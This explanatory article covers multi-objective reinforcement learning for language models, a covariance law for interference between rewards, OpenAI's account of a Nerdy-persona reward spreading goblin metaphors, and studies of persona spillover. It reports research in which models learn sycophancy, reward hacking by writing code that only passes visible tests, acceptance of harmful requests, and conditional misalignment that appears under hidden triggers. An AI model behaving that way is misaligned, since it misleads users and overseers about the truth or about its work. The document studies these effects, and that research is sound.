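*Constrained training* sets a limit on one objective and maximizes another. Safe RLHF, for example, maximizes helpfulness while requiring that a separate harm score stay below a threshold. A multiplier replaces the fixed weight on the harm score, growing while the answers break the limit and shrinking once they comply. This seems to suit qualities that a company never wants to trade away. But once the policy meets the limit, training gives it no further incentive to improve on that objective, so a lenient limit gives little protection. In the table above, Safe RLHF barely changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to the limit, so the multiplier quickly shrank.

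*Gradient-level methods* combine the objectives' gradients instead of their scores. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises that objective fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes one gradient per objective and finds their shortest weighted average. Moving in that direction raises every objective by about the same amount. Suppose clarity is nearly perfect and has a gradient of length 1, while accuracy has a lot left to gain and a gradient of length 3, at right angles to the first. The shortest average puts 90% of the weight on clarity, and both objectives rise by 0.9 per unit of step size. GAPO, proposed by Li and colleagues, first rescales both gradients to length 1. The weights are then equal, and accuracy rises by 1.5 while clarity rises by 0.5. To save memory, the researchers computed gradients for the model's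 last layer only, so the mathematical guarantee that every objective improves doesn't strictly cover their experiments.

A developer can also train *one policy steered by stated weights*. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and score the answer by summing the rewards with the same weights. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the weights toward those on which the current policy does worst. On one dataset, this took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training eleven separate policies with a weighted sum, and the resulting trade-offs between objectives were at least as good. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and at most three objectives.

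Asked which animals to hunt for fun, this policy listed deer and ducks when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licenses when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore set the weight on harmlessness to zero as easily as they can lower the weight on humor. The policy also followed stated weights fairly well for a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on, so it had apparently learned to follow weights in general.

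Researchers often compare such fronts by their *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that a set of policies dominates. *One Model for All* (2026), which also trains a single steerable policy, uses this measure but warns that higher rewards are not always better when users control the trade-off. For instance, a user who asks for a little humor probably doesn't want as much as possible.

*Model merging* trains a separate policy for each reward and then averages their weights. This keeps the rewards from competing during training, but the averaged weights may not behave like an average of the policies. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained policies for six preferences, such as concise or detailed answers, and merged the ones that matched a user's choices. With two options on each of n dimensions, there are 2ⁿ combinations of preferences, but merging requires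 only 2n policies. The merged models had the highest average win rate when GPT-4 judged the answers, but human judges preferred a single policy trained on all the combinations, which won 58.7% of its comparisons on average, against 55.3% for the merged models. Li and colleagues later found that merging a helpful policy with a harmless one gave a worse trade-off between the two goals than training on a weighted sum of the rewards.

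### When a higher total means a lower reward

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive which parts of a combined score will fall when one small training step raises that score. Their analysis uses an idealized update that raises the combined score s, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best such update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η · s), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

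For a small step, the probability of an answer changes by approximately η times its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. Multiplying these changes by the answers' rewards on objective m, and adding them up, gives the *local covariance law*:

change in the average of r_m ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s)

The law takes the covariance over the current policy's answers to one prompt, then averages it over prompts. The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on objective m. If it is negative, objective m gets worse even as the combined score rises.

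Suppose the policy can give two answers to a question. Answer A is warm and vague, and answer B is blunt and correct. They start out equally likely, and the rewards for warmth and accuracy have equal weights.

| | Warmth | Accuracy | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 55% |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 45% |

With two answers, the covariance is the product of their probabilities, the gap in accuracy and the gap in combined score:

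0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0) × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.03

With a step size of 1, the law predicts that expected accuracy falls by 0.03, from 0.300 to 0.270, and the exact update also gives 0.270. Warmth rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The combined score, which the developer set as the training target, rises from 0.40 to 0.41 even though the model is less accurate.

Repeating the step lowers accuracy further. After ten steps, the policy gives answer A 88% of the time and expected accuracy is 0.07. The covariance has shrunk in magnitude to −0.013 because the policy now rarely writes B. A covariance close to zero may therefore just mean that the expected score on an objective is already too low to fall much further.

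With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on warmth, B scores 0.42 and A scores 0.30. The covariance for accuracy is then +0.018, so accuracy rises and warmth falls. The covariance becomes positive once the weight on accuracy passes 0.625. Equal weights are not enough to raise accuracy because the answers differ by 1 point on warmth and only 0.6 on accuracy, and the reward with the larger differences has more influence on the sum.

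### Nine algorithms and very different models

Lu and Jiang then tested nine ways of combining rewards. Five combine scores, including an equally weighted sum and a constrained method, and four combine gradients, including MGDA. The main experiments used math problems from MATH-500 and three rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required the right final answer, the clarity reward required a marked final answer and visible steps, and the conciseness reward required an answer shorter than the average length of all the policy's answers so far in training.

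On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, eight of the nine algorithms improved conciseness and clarity while accuracy fell from its peak. The ninth failed to learn the task. With equal weights, accuracy rose from 0.02 to about 0.50 early in training and then fell to 0.36. A version of the model that already had instruction training ended less accurate than it began, falling from 0.48 to between 0.38 and 0.46.

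Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, showed nearly opposite results after the same training. Seven of the nine algorithms improved all three objectives, and only the equally weighted sum showed interference. Lu and Jiang also trained larger models, each with one or two of the algorithms, and the results were again split. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B. It fell slightly on DeepSeek-7B and rose along with the other objectives on Qwen3-8B.

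Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone. With only the accuracy reward, the model finished at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when trained on the rewards together, and it fell 0.059 from its peak instead of 0.141. Most of the decline in the joint run therefore came from combining the rewards. With only the conciseness reward, the model ended up writing two-token answers, none of them correct.

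The design of the conciseness reward probably contributed to the drop in accuracy. Its standard tightens as answers get shorter, so the model can always gain by cutting more. Under equal weights, answers shrank to an average of 113 tokens, compared with 505 for the model trained on accuracy alone. A small model needs longer answers to work through math problems. A fixed length limit might have hurt accuracy less, although accuracy also dropped for a while under Liu and colleagues' fixed 4,000-token limit.

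The covariance law fits only some of these results. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness fell by 0.04 while instruction-following rose by 0.19. The helpfulness reward was a word count capped at 150, so it directly conflicted with conciseness. On MATH-500, however, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, and accuracy still fell from its peak. In a summarization test, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content, although the covariance for content was negative on only 2% of prompts.

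Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law being local, meaning that it describes one step rather than where training ends up. That can't be the full explanation, because a series of steps that each raise accuracy could never lower it, so real training must differ from the idealized update in some way that matters. Real steps have a finite size and change weights that every prompt shares, while the idealized update adjusts the answers to each prompt independently. The comparison is also inexact because the covariances come from training problems and the accuracy figures from test problems.

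Researchers often check for conflict between objectives by measuring whether their gradients point in opposite directions. This would not have helped in the models that Lu and Jiang checked, because the gradients mostly didn't oppose each other, even while accuracy was falling.

### Why the model matters

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy generates, so two models could respond differently to the same rewards. Suppose we add an answer C to the example that is both warm and correct, while A and B remain equally likely. C has warmth 1 and accuracy 0.6, so its combined score under equal weights is 0.8, the highest of the three.

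If the policy never writes C, the answer that is both warm and correct, accuracy collapses as before. If it starts out writing C 10% of the time, accuracy dips from 0.33 to 0.31 over the first two steps and then recovers, reaching 0.49 after ten, because C becomes more likely relative to both other answers. If it starts out writing C more than a quarter of the time, accuracy rises from the start. Training can therefore improve warmth and accuracy together, but only if the policy can already write answers that are both warm and correct.

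Lu and Jiang's theory gives more general conditions under which the combined score keeps rising toward its maximum instead of stalling. Progress is easier when the policy already gives the best answer a substantial probability, when that answer's score is high, and when the weight changes that favor its individual tokens reinforce one another instead of canceling out. Where these conditions fail, training can get stuck on answers that satisfy only the easy objectives.

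This account of the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 is plausible but untested, because some of the quantities involved would take too much computation to calculate for real language models. It does fit one observation, which is that Qwen3-8B's answers also got shorter but leveled off at around 650 tokens, while those of the other large models shrank to about 100. Answers of that length may have been short enough to earn the conciseness reward and long enough to be right.

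### Adjusting the weights during training

Lu and Jiang use the law to build a controller called COVER. At every step, it estimates the covariance between each objective's reward and how strongly training is reinforcing each answer, and keeps a running average for each objective. If an objective's average is below a target, COVER increases that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, though raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

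The table shows the effect of different targets for accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The drop is the difference between peak and final accuracy.

| Target | Final accuracy | Drop | Final conciseness | Accuracy's final share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 33% |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 46% |
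| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 61% |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 74% |

At the highest target, 0.40, final accuracy rises from 0.358 to 0.435 and the drop shrinks from 0.149 to 0.101. But the covariance never gets near that target; it usually lies between 0.05 and 0.16. COVER therefore raises the weight on accuracy at every step until it makes up 74% of the total, and conciseness declines. With a target inside the normal range, where the controller would respond to actual changes in the covariance, COVER did no better than equal weights. Much of the gain may come from giving accuracy more weight, as in the example where a weight of 0.7 flipped the sign.

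The timing of the weight changes might still matter. On IFEval, COVER scored 0.714 on following instructions, while fixed weights set to COVER's averages scored 0.676. In a single run on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell 0.04 from its peak with COVER, compared with 0.20 under equal weights. But COVER could not stop the collapse in the summarization test. On Qwen2.5-7B, only the most cautious target both reduced the drop reliably and finished ahead of equal weights.

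### From three objectives to thousands of users

These experiments combined two or three generic objectives, mostly scored by simple rules, in models of at most 8 billion parameters. None of the rewards represented an individual user. The law itself works for any number of rewards, however, and for a weighted sum it splits into parts:

Cov(r_m, s) = w_1 · Cov(r_m, r_1) + … + w_M · Cov(r_m, r_M)

Whether training raises or lowers a reward depends, to first order, on that reward's covariance with the weighted sum of all the rewards. This covariance is the reward's own variance times its weight, which is never negative, plus its weighted covariances with the other rewards, which can be negative. With two rewards of equal weight and equal variance, the total can't be negative, so neither reward can fall at first order, however much they conflict. With many rewards, this protection nearly disappears.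 Suppose 1,000 users' rewards score the same answer, each with a weight of 0.001 and a variance of 1. Ben's own reward contributes 0.001 to his total. If its average correlation with the other rewards is −0.01, they contribute about −0.010, so the total is negative and training makes the answers worse for Ben.

That calculation applies when a company pools its users' rewards. In personalized training, only Ana's own reward and general rewards for qualities such as accuracy and safety would score her conversations. The law then describes how what Ana likes competes with what the company wants from every answer. The same competition can arise when a company adds a new reward to an existing mix, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up ratings.

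In this arrangement Ana's reward and Ben's never score the same answer, so the covariance law has no covariance between them to measure. The law applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes any system prompt or user profile. The idealized update moves probability among the possible answers to Ana's prompt and leaves the probabilities of answers to Ben's prompt unchanged. In a real model, training on Ana's prompt can still change Ben's answers through the shared weights. The law can explain interference within one context, but it can't by itself explain spillover from one persona or user to another.

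## How a reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality changed its other answers

In the clearest public case of spillover in a deployed product, ChatGPT began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. For example, it might call a mysterious software fault a gremlin in the parser. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI published an investigation that traced the habit to its reward for the Nerdy personality.

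### How OpenAI found the source

The investigation began with a different complaint. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users said the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be part of the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" turned out to have risen by 175% since the launch, to 2.75 times its earlier level, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. (Its account gives only relative changes, so outsiders can't tell how common the words were.)

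The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio between the two rates is

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

In other words, goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

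The habit of mentioning goblins had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying it. Nerdy's system prompt could also have led to goblins, even without a reward, because it instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a personality called Nerdy may talk more about fantasy games.

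OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the rest of the answer. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been livelier throughout, and the reward may have favored the liveliness. A better test would replace "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and score it again. If the score barely changed, deleting creature words from the training data would leave the reward's actual bias in place.

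### How far the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond those answers, it tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Equal proportional increases can differ greatly in absolute size. Suppose 4% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of other answers mention a goblin, and both rates quadruple. The Nerdy rate rises by 12 percentage points and the other rate by 0.15, which most users would never notice. Still, equal proportional increases are what we would expect if the model learned to favor the word in general. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If training adds 1.39 to the score of "goblin" in all contexts, the word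 becomes about four times as likely wherever it was rare, because e^1.39 ≈ 4. If the model had learned to mention goblins only as Nerdy, the rate would rise only with the Nerdy prompt.

The figures from actual use fit this less well. According to PC Gamer, a chart published with OpenAI's account shows that mentions of goblins rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional. Goblins became about 40 times as common under Nerdy, compared with 1.6 times under the default. The default figure is uncertain, because a blog post on the same findings, *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), gives a fall of 3.2%.

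One comparison follows a model during training, while the other compares two finished products, which may differ in many other ways. OpenAI doesn't name the model in the training comparison or give the numbers. The large rises under Quirky and Friendly look like spillover from Nerdy, which those personalities resemble, but they may have had their own rewards that also favored creatures. So the habit fairly clearly spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but it's much less certain how much of it reached people using ChatGPT's default setting.

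### How goblins got into the training data

Reinforcement learning was only part of OpenAI's explanation. The company also described a feedback loop:

1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn the reward contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
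5. The model learns from the examples to produce the word even more readily.

The fourth step can spread a behavior beyond the persona in which it was rewarded. Suppose the model, playing Nerdy, gives an excellent explanation of a coding error and calls the error a goblin. If developers save the explanation as a good example but leave out the Nerdy prompt, the next model learns to call errors goblins even for programmers who haven't chosen Nerdy. If they keep the prompt, it mostly learns to do this for Nerdy's users. OpenAI doesn't specify which it did. Answers written without the prompt could also have passed on the habit, since mentions of goblins had become more common in them too.

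When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had. Nerdy's system prompt can't explain that increase, so GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that training had built the habit into the weights.

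OpenAI says GPT-5.5 was affected because its training started before the company had found the cause. The contaminated examples are an obvious way this could have happened. But OpenAI may also have used the Nerdy reward while training GPT-5.5, since a company can train a personality and then decide not to offer it. OpenAI does not say whether it did.

So the reward could have changed other answers directly, through the shared weights, or indirectly, through examples that a later model imitated. If the examples caused most of the change, a company could prevent much of the spillover by keeping one persona's answers out of the shared training data, but if the direct effect was larger, it would also have to change the reinforcement learning. To tell the two effects apart, OpenAI would need to train otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward but no creature examples and another with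 the examples but no reward. It hasn't published such a comparison, though there are laboratory reproductions of goblin training, which the next section describes.

### The fixes

OpenAI began by retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins and gremlins became much rarer in GPT-5.4's answers, but this doesn't mean the model had changed. If Nerdy's users had switched to other personalities that mentioned "goblin" at the average rate for the rest of ChatGPT, mentions of the word would have fallen by about two-thirds without any change to the model's weights.

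The company then removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Both steps came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The company therefore instructed Codex in its prompt not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

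Outsiders discovered the instruction before OpenAI explained it. Wired reported it on a Tuesday, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Some people suspected a publicity stunt, which Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, denied in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*. Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, provides some independent evidence that the habit was real. It plotted creature words in its own traffic and saw the change across GPT models, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Arena's data can't confirm the cause, for which the public has only OpenAI's explanation.

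### What critics have questioned

One objection is that the goblins predate GPT-5.1. The blog Ace Linguist (2026) reports that they began appearing regularly in its author's own chats in late March 2025, more than seven months before that model. It suggests that the models picked up a style of humor from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins. OpenAI concedes that the pattern may have begun before November, but argues that an internet trend should have spread more evenly instead of clustering under one personality.

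Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds that reply reasonable but insufficient, because the model could have learned the word from the internet and the reward could then have made it common. This seems right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, so early mentions of goblins are consistent with OpenAI's account. OpenAI doesn't reveal when it started training on the Nerdy reward, which is a bigger gap. Without that date, nobody outside the company can tell whether the reward caused the 175% rise after GPT-5.1 or only the later growth.

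OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures, saying only that it caused this unknowingly. Bogdanovici asks whether the scores came from human preferences, a separate reward model, an AI judge or a style classifier, and OpenAI's account doesn't specify. Before that account was published, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters loved goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their taste. An AI judge could have produced the same result if it treated a goblin as an easy sign that an answer was playful. A company could correct for a few raters' taste by collecting choices from more people, but to correct an AI judge's mistake it would have to rewrite the judge's criteria.

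Critics also called the fix superficial. Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer described OpenAI's instruction to Codex as a band-aid, and Bogdanovici points out that such an instruction leaves the tendency in the weights. OpenAI practically agrees, since it published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back. But the instruction was a stopgap for a model whose training was already under way. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, which addresses the cause it identified, though there is no measurement of whether these changes worked.

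In September 2026, OpenAI published a note on how its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models communicate. According to Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, the note addresses stock terminology and awkward phrasing by presenting goals and selected side-by-side examples, but it doesn't give an overall rate of tics.

In the review, which covers eight developers up to October 1, 2026, the closest thing to a similar disclosure from another company comes from Xiaomi. In September, Xiaomi found that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model was repeating identical tool calls (requests to run an outside program), and it replaced the model with a corrected version three days after launch. Wu and colleagues don't connect the repetition to a persona or its reward, so it isn't a case of persona spillover.

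### Habits that are harder to count

Other companies may have had similar spillover without noticing. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that people caught this case only because the habit involved a single noun, which anyone can search for. A change in how often a model uses a tool, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, would be much harder to spot. It concludes that spillover is probably far more common than the known cases suggest. This is plausible, but the essay has no measurements of the hidden cases.

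Even ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was easy to miss with the wrong test. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of asking GPT models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The article took this as evidence against an effect of RLHF, but OpenAI then reported roughly such an effect. The model used goblins in metaphors, so questions that gave it no reason to use a metaphor were unlikely to reveal the habit. Ten attempts are also very few, since a word that appears in one answer out of 200 will be missing from all ten answers 95% of the time.

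Mentioning a goblin while explaining a coding error does little harm, and the episode provides no direct evidence that rewards for a persona can spread something worse, such as dishonesty or flattery. But Bogdanovici notes that OpenAI's account never returns to the complaint that started the investigation, that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. The company measured how often goblins appeared but hasn't disclosed whether compliments or unearned agreement also increased.

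## Why a behavior trained under one persona spreads or stays confined

OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model still mentioned goblins without that prompt. In some laboratory experiments, a habit trained under one system prompt almost never appears under another. Both outcomes are possible because a model uses the same weights to compute all its answers, but the prompt affects how much each weight matters to a given answer.

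### How one training step changes other answers

Suppose the policy, under persona A, answers a prompt x with y, and the answer gets a positive advantage. Training moves the weights a small step along the gradient of log π(y | x, A), the direction that raises this log-probability fastest. The probability of answering another prompt x′ with y′ under persona B depends on the same weights. For a small step, its log-probability changes by approximately

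η · advantage · ⟨∇ log π(y′ | x′, B), ∇ log π(y | x, A)⟩

Here η is the step size, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the gradients involve different weights, the product is close to zero and persona B stays as it was. If they point in similar directions, y′ becomes more likely too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses this influence of one example on another to explain several kinds of fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the version for reinforcement learning, in which every sampled answer contributes a change weighted by its reward.

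Tomihari splits the overlap into two parts. One part depends only on how similar the two texts are in the model's last internal representation, just before it picks a token. These representations tend to be alike, with an average cosine similarity between different samples (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If the similarities are never negative, this part of the update boosts the rewarded token more than any other token in every context, which would make a rewarded "goblin" more likely everywhere. The other part, which involves the deeper layers, can distinguish contexts better and may offset this. Training also makes words in low-scoring answers less likely, so a word that is equally common in good and bad answers should gain little.

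*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) tested whether similar representations cause a behavior to spread, using different subjects rather than different personas as contexts. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 acceptable answers, such as advice to share research data, and then asked questions for which the same advice would be wrong, such as what to do with the data of a mobile app's users. The rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%. Both sets of questions had similar representations before training, and training shifted them in similar ways. Reducing this similarity during training made misaligned answers much rarer in most settings. However, the models also fit the training answers somewhat less well, so weaker learning may account for some of the drop.

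### A two-part illustration

A toy model shows how a habit can spread partway. It is only an illustration, and real weights don't divide so neatly. Let p be the probability that an answer shows the habit, and suppose that under each persona

log( p / (1 − p) ) = shared term + persona term

The left side is the log-odds of the habit. Training under persona A raises both terms, because increasing either one makes the habit more likely. If training adds 1 to each, the log-odds rise by 2 under persona A and by 1 under every other persona. This multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4 under A and by e ≈ 2.7 elsewhere. A habit that started in 1% of every persona's answers would then appear in 6.9% of A's answers and 2.7% of the other personas' answers.

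If training had added 2 only to the shared term, the habit would have appeared in 6.9% of answers under every persona. Adding 2 only to the persona term would have left the rate at 1% under the other personas.

The spread also depends on how common the habit already is under the training prompt. To take a habit from 1% to 64%, training has to raise its log-odds by 5.2. If half of that goes into the shared term, the odds elsewhere rise 13-fold. If the habit starts at 30%, its log-odds need to rise by only 1.4, and the same split only doubles the odds elsewhere. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues similarly that a trait spreads less when the training prompt already asks for it because the model is under less pressure to learn the trait in general. Its experiments used only supervised fine-tuning.

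### The Persona Hierarchy Model

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) proposes that the shared component is the default persona, which influences the model's behavior under every other persona. On this hypothesis, training under a prompt that elicits something close to the default changes the shared component, so the behavior spreads. Training under a prompt that elicits a very different character mostly changes a local component, so the behavior stays confined to that character.

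The idea was motivated by a small experiment that trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When a system prompt told the trained model to refuse them, its acceptance rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the untrained model accepted none. When the prompt said to accept everything, the untrained model still rejected about a quarter of the requests. So instructions shifted the default behavior without fully replacing it.

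To test the hypothesis, they needed a measure of spread. They defined *narrowness* as

rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

in percentage points, leaving out prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. For example, when Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, for a narrowness of 16.6. A low value indicates spread only if the model has actually learned the behavior, because a model that never mentions goblins also has a narrowness of zero.

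They also measured how far each prompt moves the model from its default persona. They put the prompt in front of 10,000 passages of web text, recorded the model's internal activations at the last input token, and averaged them into a *persona vector*. The distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their persona vectors, averaged over a band of middle layers. They measured each prompt's distance from the default before any fine-tuning, so they could use it as a prediction.

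They then fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviors, 15 training prompts and two starting models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts included a secretary, an angel, an amnesiac and a homunculus. The behaviors were:

- mentioning goblins
- reasoning concisely about math problems
- sycophancy, which the models learned from examples of praising users for correct arithmetic, and which the researchers measured by how often the models endorsed wrong arithmetic
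- reward hacking, here meaning code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem.

Prompts farther from the default produced narrower habits. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The squares of these correlations suggest that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few extreme prompts, were lower, at 0.60 for Qwen and 0.47 for Llama.

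This supports the hypothesis, but it would also fit a simpler account in which the default persona has no special role. Under the gradient argument, a habit should spread between any two prompts that the model represents similarly. Most of the evaluation prompts may resemble the default more than they resemble a persona like the homunculus, so distance from the default could just be a proxy for distance from the other prompts. For two prompts that are close to each other but far from the default, the gradient argument predicts that habits would spread between them, while the Persona Hierarchy Model, at least in its simple form, predicts confinement. The reported correlations use only the distance from the default, so they can't show which account is right.

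### Where in the input a habit is carried

A chat model's input always begins with the system prompt, followed by the user's message and a short marker that opens the assistant's turn. The marker is the same under every persona. If a shared component exists, it might act at the marker, while a persona's own component might act at the system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*. They ran a fine-tuned model but, at one layer, replaced its activations for certain tokens with those of the model before fine-tuning. If this makes a habit rarer, the replaced activations were helping to produce it. When the goblin habit was narrow, patching the system prompt removed much of it, while patching the assistant marker did little. The opposite was true for the model that had learned the habit as a "helpful assistant", where the habit was broad. Reward hacking usually spread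 more, and in most models patching the marker reduced it more than patching the system prompt did.

These results give some mechanistic evidence for the two-part illustration. A habit that depends on how the model processes the words "You are an angel" has nothing to trigger it when those words are missing. However, the patching experiments covered only two of the four behaviors and always used the training prompt. They didn't show that patching the marker stops a habit from appearing under other prompts.

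A behavior tied to a particular prompt can also appear under other prompts that resemble it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The resulting models behaved well on standard questions but badly on questions that shared some feature with the harmful examples, such as a request to format the answer as Python code. A developer who tests only the default persona could easily miss this behavior, and a user could trigger it by accident.

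### How earlier training broadens later spread

Companies train models in several stages, so a persona's training rarely starts from a fresh model. Zhao and colleagues imitated this by teaching a model a behavior under the default prompt and then training it under one of three persona prompts. When both stages taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness after the second stage was 4.8, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, in percent.

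| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

The drop in narrowness is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the first stage had already spread goblin mentions to other prompts. But the second stage also raised mentions under those prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%, while the same training on a fresh model had left them at 0.4%.

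Even this could be an effect of measuring in percentage points. Going from 46.4% to 68.0% multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If a fresh model went from mentioning goblins in 0.1% of its answers to 0.4%, the odds would multiply by about 4. That is a larger push on the shared term, but a rise of only 0.3 percentage points. Training a habit under the default prompt may therefore raise its rate to a level where further pushes change it by more percentage points, without making those pushes any stronger.

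Two other results are harder to explain this way. When the first stage taught goblins and the second taught sycophancy, the narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4, although the goblin examples weren't meant to teach sycophancy. In another experiment, the first stage taught none of the target behaviors. It trained the model to respond to web text under a persona prompt exactly as it would under the default prompt. This brought the persona closer to the default, and behaviors trained later spread more widely in all nine combinations of prompt and behavior tested.

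One of those prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which describes a nerdy, playful and wise mentor. Aligning it with the default cut the distance between them by 94%. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. But it only fell from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions, so most of their confinement must have had another cause. A control run gives an idea of how noisy these numbers are. Aligning two unrelated personas with each other barely changed the Nerdy prompt's distance from the default, yet narrowness fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking.

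### Why ChatGPT's goblins spread further

A narrowness of 61.9 means that goblin mentions trained under the Nerdy sentence mostly stayed confined to responses given under that sentence. But when OpenAI trained under its full Nerdy prompt, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is a difference in percentage points and the other is a ratio. In the previous section's example, where both rates quadrupled, narrowness would be 15.8 points. But by GPT-5.5 the habit was clearly appearing outside its original prompt, which still needs an explanation.

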